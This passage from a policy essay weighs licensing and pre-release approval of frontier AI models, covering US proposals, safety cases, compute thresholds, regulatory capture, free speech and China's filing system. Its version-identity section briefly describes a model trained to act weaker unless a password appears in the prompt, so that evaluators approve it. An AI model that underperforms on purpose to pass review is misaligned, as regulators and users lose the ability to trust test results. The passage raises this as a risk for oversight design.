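In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's October draft. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

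David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic's own draft would override some state AI laws and make it harder for officials to suspend its models. But the November plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's training runs and delay its use of its best models, which could hurt the company and so weakens the suspicion. Whether the plan favoured large companies would depend on details such as which developers it covered and who paid for the evaluators.

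### Prospects

State legislatures have so far preferred lighter rules than licensing. California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed while more modest ones became law. A federal licensing bill would have to pass where strict state proposals failed, but the events of 2026 have given Congress reasons to act that the states lacked when they passed their laws.

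Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto. In early December, only SAFE among the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals had a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy.

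## Which features could carry over to advanced AI

American lawmakers who want power over AI releases can borrow from rules that other regulators have used for decades, but a rule that works for slot machines may fail for chatbots. One way to judge whether a feature will transfer is to identify the condition that makes it work where it is used now, then check whether that condition holds for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

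*Certified Safe* cites a rule that American airliners must have an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots lose consciousness. The rule works because its drafters could foresee the danger and an inspector can test the door. A rule requiring AI agents to have a shutdown command, for example, would meet the same two conditions. A rule that a model must never help anyone build a weapon would meet neither, because nobody can foresee every way of asking for help or check every answer.

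| Feature | Condition that makes it work | Does the condition hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Outsiders can compare an entry with the product | Yes, if each entry gives the exact version and its test results |
| Named responsible person | The person controls the product and is within reach of the courts | Yes for domestic developers, but not for many foreign ones |
| Regulator access before release | The product has a clear launch, and officials know how to test it | Yes for public launches, if the regulator can hire experts |
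| Published pass marks | Experts agree on what a safe product does, and knowing the test doesn't help an unsafe one pass | Only for narrow limits, such as a spending cap |
| Accredited outside assessors | Assessors share a standard and gain nothing from leniency | Not yet |
| Version identity | The recorded files determine the product's behaviour, and inspectors can reach the running copy | Partly |
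| Pre-approved change plans | A test can show whether an update stays within the plan | Only for abilities that testers can measure |
| Control through distributors | Nearly all users depend on a few companies that can check for approval | Yes for phone apps, but not for downloads or internal use |

The register and the responsible person would be the easiest to adopt, since few companies train frontier models. The responsible person should have the authority to stop a release, because otherwise a company could name a junior employee. Officials in China and the United States have already shown that they can get early access to models. Outside assessors would take longer to introduce, because they need an agreed standard. Europe's shortage of medical assessors also suggests that a law can increase demand for experts much faster than the supply can grow.

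Pass marks, version identity and control through distributors are the hardest to transfer.

### Pass marks

Before a commercial rocket launch, the operator must show that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gases and blast is no more than 0.0001, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can set such a number because engineers know how rockets break up and where the pieces fall. *Certified Safe* points out that nobody has a reliable way to calculate a comparable figure for most AI risks.

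A regulator could instead list every serious danger and set a requirement for each, as the FAA does for airliners in thousands of detailed conditions. For AI, such a list would involve a lot of guesswork. Regulators could easily assume that no future harm will be much worse than the worst so far, a mistake that *Certified Safe* calls the "Lucretius problem". Dangers can also combine. A model might stay within the limits for hacking and for deceiving people, yet use a little of each to trick an employee into revealing a password.

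*Certified Safe* would let developers meet the vaguer requirements with a structured argument, which other industries call a safety case. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. It might argue that the model doesn't know some essential steps, that its search tool can't find them, and that customers can't retrain it to supply them. The regulator would examine the evidence for each claim. If any of them is false, the whole argument fails, so long arguments are weaker than they look. A regulator that is 99% sure of each of ten independent claims can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true:

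0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90

A safety case suits a fast-moving technology better than a fixed pass mark. The regulator can publish the claims a developer must prove and keep the test questions secret. But someone has to decide whether the developer's argument is good enough, and two competent officials could disagree.

### Version identity

Gambling inspectors can compare a fingerprint of the installed files with the one in the test report. With AI, the test can mislead even when the fingerprints match. As *Certified Safe* explains, a developer can train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. A company could therefore give officials the same file it planned to release, have them judge it harmless, and then unlock its full abilities for customers. Officials could make this harder by following the training, so they know roughly how capable the model should be.

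The model may also be the wrong thing to regulate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and that future models may keep learning while people use them. Ball would rather regulate the company, including its security, internal models and working practices. This would cover much that a release licence misses, but, as with gambling suppliers, licensing the company is not enough by itself. A regulator would probably have to supervise the company and also examine any model that was much more capable than the last. It should still record fingerprints, even if models change often, because investigators would need to know which version people were using when an accident happened.

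### Control through distributors

App stores can refuse an unapproved chatbot, but they have no control over a model that its developer releases for download or keeps for its own staff. Frontier developers also depend on the few companies that own very large data centres. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) sketches how licensing could start with those data centres. Under this scheme, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre that trains frontier models. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in it and another to offer the model to customers.

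Cloud companies could also verify their customers' identities, as banks do, to stop a developer from hiding one large training run by splitting it between several orders. An American order of 2023, since rescinded, told owners to report any computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the order's threshold for reporting a model, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in:

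10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so an inspector would have several weeks to notice one.

Data centres are good checkpoints for training, but running a finished model takes much less equipment. A developer could complete a supervised training run and then secretly copy the model for its own engineers. Officials might learn of this only from an employee. American regulators got their explanation from Volkswagen this way in August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them about the cheating software. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

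### The case for approval

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early case for licensing. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it, and a licence would restrict those companies but might also protect them from new rivals. The paper gives three reasons for treating frontier models differently from ordinary software: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and a model can spread quickly through theft or open release.

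Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one, to prevent harm instead of punishing it afterwards. A licence for release alone would come too late if a thief copied the model from the laboratory. It would also not cover a model that the developer never planned to sell and used only to create other products. Governments already supervise some risky research in similar ways. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, and most laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections.

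The group said licensing would be justified only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not control. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. The condition is easier to meet now that models have hacking abilities like those reported for Anthropic's Mythos.

*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure with five stages:

1. The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. A model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations enters the approval process.
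2. The developer predicts what the model will be able to do at several points in its training, and describes its security. The regulator must authorise the training run.
3. The developer tests the unfinished model at those points. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the developer may have to pause. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on the requirements for release and on experiments to show that the model meets them.
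4. The developer runs the experiments. The regulator repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing which, and can add tests of its own. Its approval specifies how the developer may release the model.
5. After release, the developer and regulator repeat some tests, the developer reports incidents, and officials carry out inspections.

The predictions are the best part of this design. If a model turns out far more capable than its developer forecast, the developer evidently doesn't understand what it is building, and the regulator can act on that without first defining safe behaviour. The timetable is out of date because it assumes a new generation of models every one or two years. The design could still work if the regulator required only models with large jumps in ability to go through every stage.

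*Certified Safe* also grades twelve difficulties with its own proposal and calls five of them "deep", meaning approval cannot succeed without a lot more work on them. They include writing the requirements, proving that a model meets them, and catching a company that secretly uses an unapproved model.

### What the FDA has that an AI regulator lacks

In a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*, Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the comparison with medicines. *Certified Safe* reports that they found AI a poor match for "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval normally operates. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Officials can also draw on decades of records about earlier drugs. An AI regulator has few records of severe harm, and it can't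 run a trial in which volunteers carry out real attacks.

Approval also relies on honest data from the applicant. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well, because newer products earn more than older ones and the companies will need the FDA's approval again. *Certified Safe* expects the same of AI developers, whose best models soon fall behind those of their rivals. Aircraft makers seek approval for new designs much less often, which may help explain why Boeing misled the FAA about the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion.

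This incentive lasts only while a developer expects to need further approvals. If a company believed its next model would put it permanently ahead of everyone else, it would have much less reason to care about the regulator's goodwill, even though a regulator would most want to see that model.

### How much time a licence could buy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rejected AI licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that catching them would require ever wider surveillance as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60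 days. The cloud prices they cite imply a cost of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the low end, but thousands of companies could afford even the higher figure.

They concluded that licensing only the most powerful models would, at most, "buy a few years of time". How many years depends on how fast costs fall. Ball expects an expensive ability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million after three years. If costs only halved every eight months, as they did from better training methods alone between 2012 and 2023, the same drop would take six to seven years.

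Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a licence cannot keep an ability scarce for ever. A three-year delay would still be valuable, because software makers could use the most capable models to find and fix flaws before most criminals had anything comparable. But the delay would end as soon as any developer published the weights of such a model.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) emphasize resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience to become central to managing the risks. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

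Licensing and resilience are more compatible than they appear in the 2023 argument. A hospital benefits from secure computers whoever has the best model, and a delay achieves little unless someone uses it to secure the computers. Licensing would conflict with resilience if the approval process kept the best defensive tools from the people who need them. A licensing law should therefore give hospitals, software makers and other defenders quick access to new models.

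### Concentration, capture and expertise

Licensing could leave very few companies in control of the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when thousands of apps rely on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. Similarly, if many employers screen applicants with one model, they may all reject the same person. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise small companies' compliance costs.

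Much of the concentration comes from the cost of training, which would exist without a licence, and a high threshold would spare most small companies. A more serious problem, which Ball raises, is that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller companies that can't afford the procedure. The regulator would have to keep revising the threshold, and each revision would give large companies another chance to lobby for one that suits them.

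Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. Ball explains that officials in a technical field tend to defer to the people who know most about it, and those people often work for the regulated companies. Other groups would lobby the regulator too. For example, lawyers and doctors worried about competition might press it to require that a licensed professional review an AI model's advice.

Anderljung and colleagues propose several defences against regulatory capture, such as independent experts and a waiting period before former officials can work for companies they regulated. A narrow law would probably help more. If an agency could refuse a model only for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, it could not refuse one to protect lawyers from competition.

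The agency would also need staff who understand the models. Smith suggests the agency could be part of the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, or the Energy Department, whose laboratories have supercomputers and nuclear experts. Ball doubts Congress would fund it adequately, because the Commerce bureau that enforces the controls on AI chips is short of money and uses outdated computer systems.

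Yet Ball acknowledges that the American and British AI safety institutes have recruited capable people. The American institute, now called CAISI, tested Anthropic's safeguards during the dispute of June 2026. An AI regulator would also have so few developers to supervise that it could be much smaller than the FDA, which had a budget of about $7.2 billion in 2024. Its main difficulty would be hiring people the developers also want.

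### Prior approval and free speech

American courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require permission to speak, and some software counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule that required him to get a government licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal court agreed that the program's source code was speech. An appeals court also sided with him but did not extend the protection to object code, the version that machines read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law is unsettled.

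Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, and probably also protects text that people create with a chatbot. It probably does not protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They still expect courts to allow approval rules for AI models if Congress passes a law authorizing them. They think secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

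American law already sets conditions for some prior approval systems. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system because it lacked safeguards. The Court required a film board to decide within a short, fixed time and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case promptly. If judges applied the same rules to AI, a regulator could not leave a developer waiting indefinitely, as China's game regulator did with game studios. These safeguards would improve a licensing law even if the Constitution did not require them, though for the most dangerous models Congress might want the developer to wait until the court had ruled.

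### Private certification

Ball would have the government authorise several competing private bodies, rather than a central regulator, to certify developers that take more than ordinary care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. For example, if a criminal used a certified company's model to commit fraud, the victims generally could not sue the company.

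Private bodies could probably adopt new tests faster than a government agency, and pay their experts better. But competition between them can reward leniency, as it has with some of Europe's notified bodies. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. A government could go further and choose the assessor itself, as researchers did for the pollution audits in Gujarat.

The greater weakness is that the scheme is voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out. Protection from lawsuits would give little reason to join to a company that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it long before it had paid the damages. Private assessors would work better in a compulsory system with a regulator that could stop a release, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act proposes.

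### Has licensing been cheap for China?

China requires clearance for public chatbots, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have thrived there. Their success does not by itself show that licensing does little harm to an AI industry.

But the burden on Chinese developers has been much lighter than this suggests. Some cities pay companies generously to file, and developers can usually sell to businesses, serve customers abroad or publish model weights without making the large-model filing.

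Most importantly, new versions rarely need a new filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot together released at least ten versions in 2025. If each version had needed its own review of two to five months, the reviews would have added up to at least 20 months.

The successful companies are also a biased sample, and nobody knows how much faster the industry might have grown without the reviews. Still, China's experience is evidence against the claim that requiring any approval before release would destroy an AI industry, since China's has grown quickly with generous subsidies and a review of each family of models. But a safety regulator would want to review every large jump in ability, which no country has yet tried.

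### Can the procedure work without the censorship?

China's review procedure would work just as well with questions unrelated to censorship, although others conclude that democracies can learn nothing from a system built for it. An American agency could not lawfully make chatbots reflect "core socialist values" as the Chinese regulator does, but an official could use the same test account to ask for malicious code instead of criticism of the Communist Party. An app store can check an approval number whatever the reviewers were looking for. The EU already uses a similar procedure, with technical files and outside assessors, to keep pacemakers safe.

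The officials' discretion is harder to remove than the censorship. China's rules are vague, which suits censorship because the limits of acceptable speech shift with politics and officials cannot write them all down in advance. A safety regulator would want similar discretion for a more respectable reason, since nobody can yet list everything that makes a model dangerous. The American officials who forced Fable 5 off the market also used wide discretion, though they were not enforcing a censorship rule.

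A law could limit this discretion by listing the dangers that justify a refusal, setting a deadline, requiring written reasons and letting the developer appeal to a court. Officials would still have to judge how much a model's advice would help someone make a virus, but they could not delay a chatbot's approval because it mocked the president.

Some danger would remain, because once officials can examine every important model before the public uses it, a later government could have them check for political offences too. American courts would probably strike down an openly political test, but they might be much slower to intervene if the government called it a matter of national security and kept the evidence secret.
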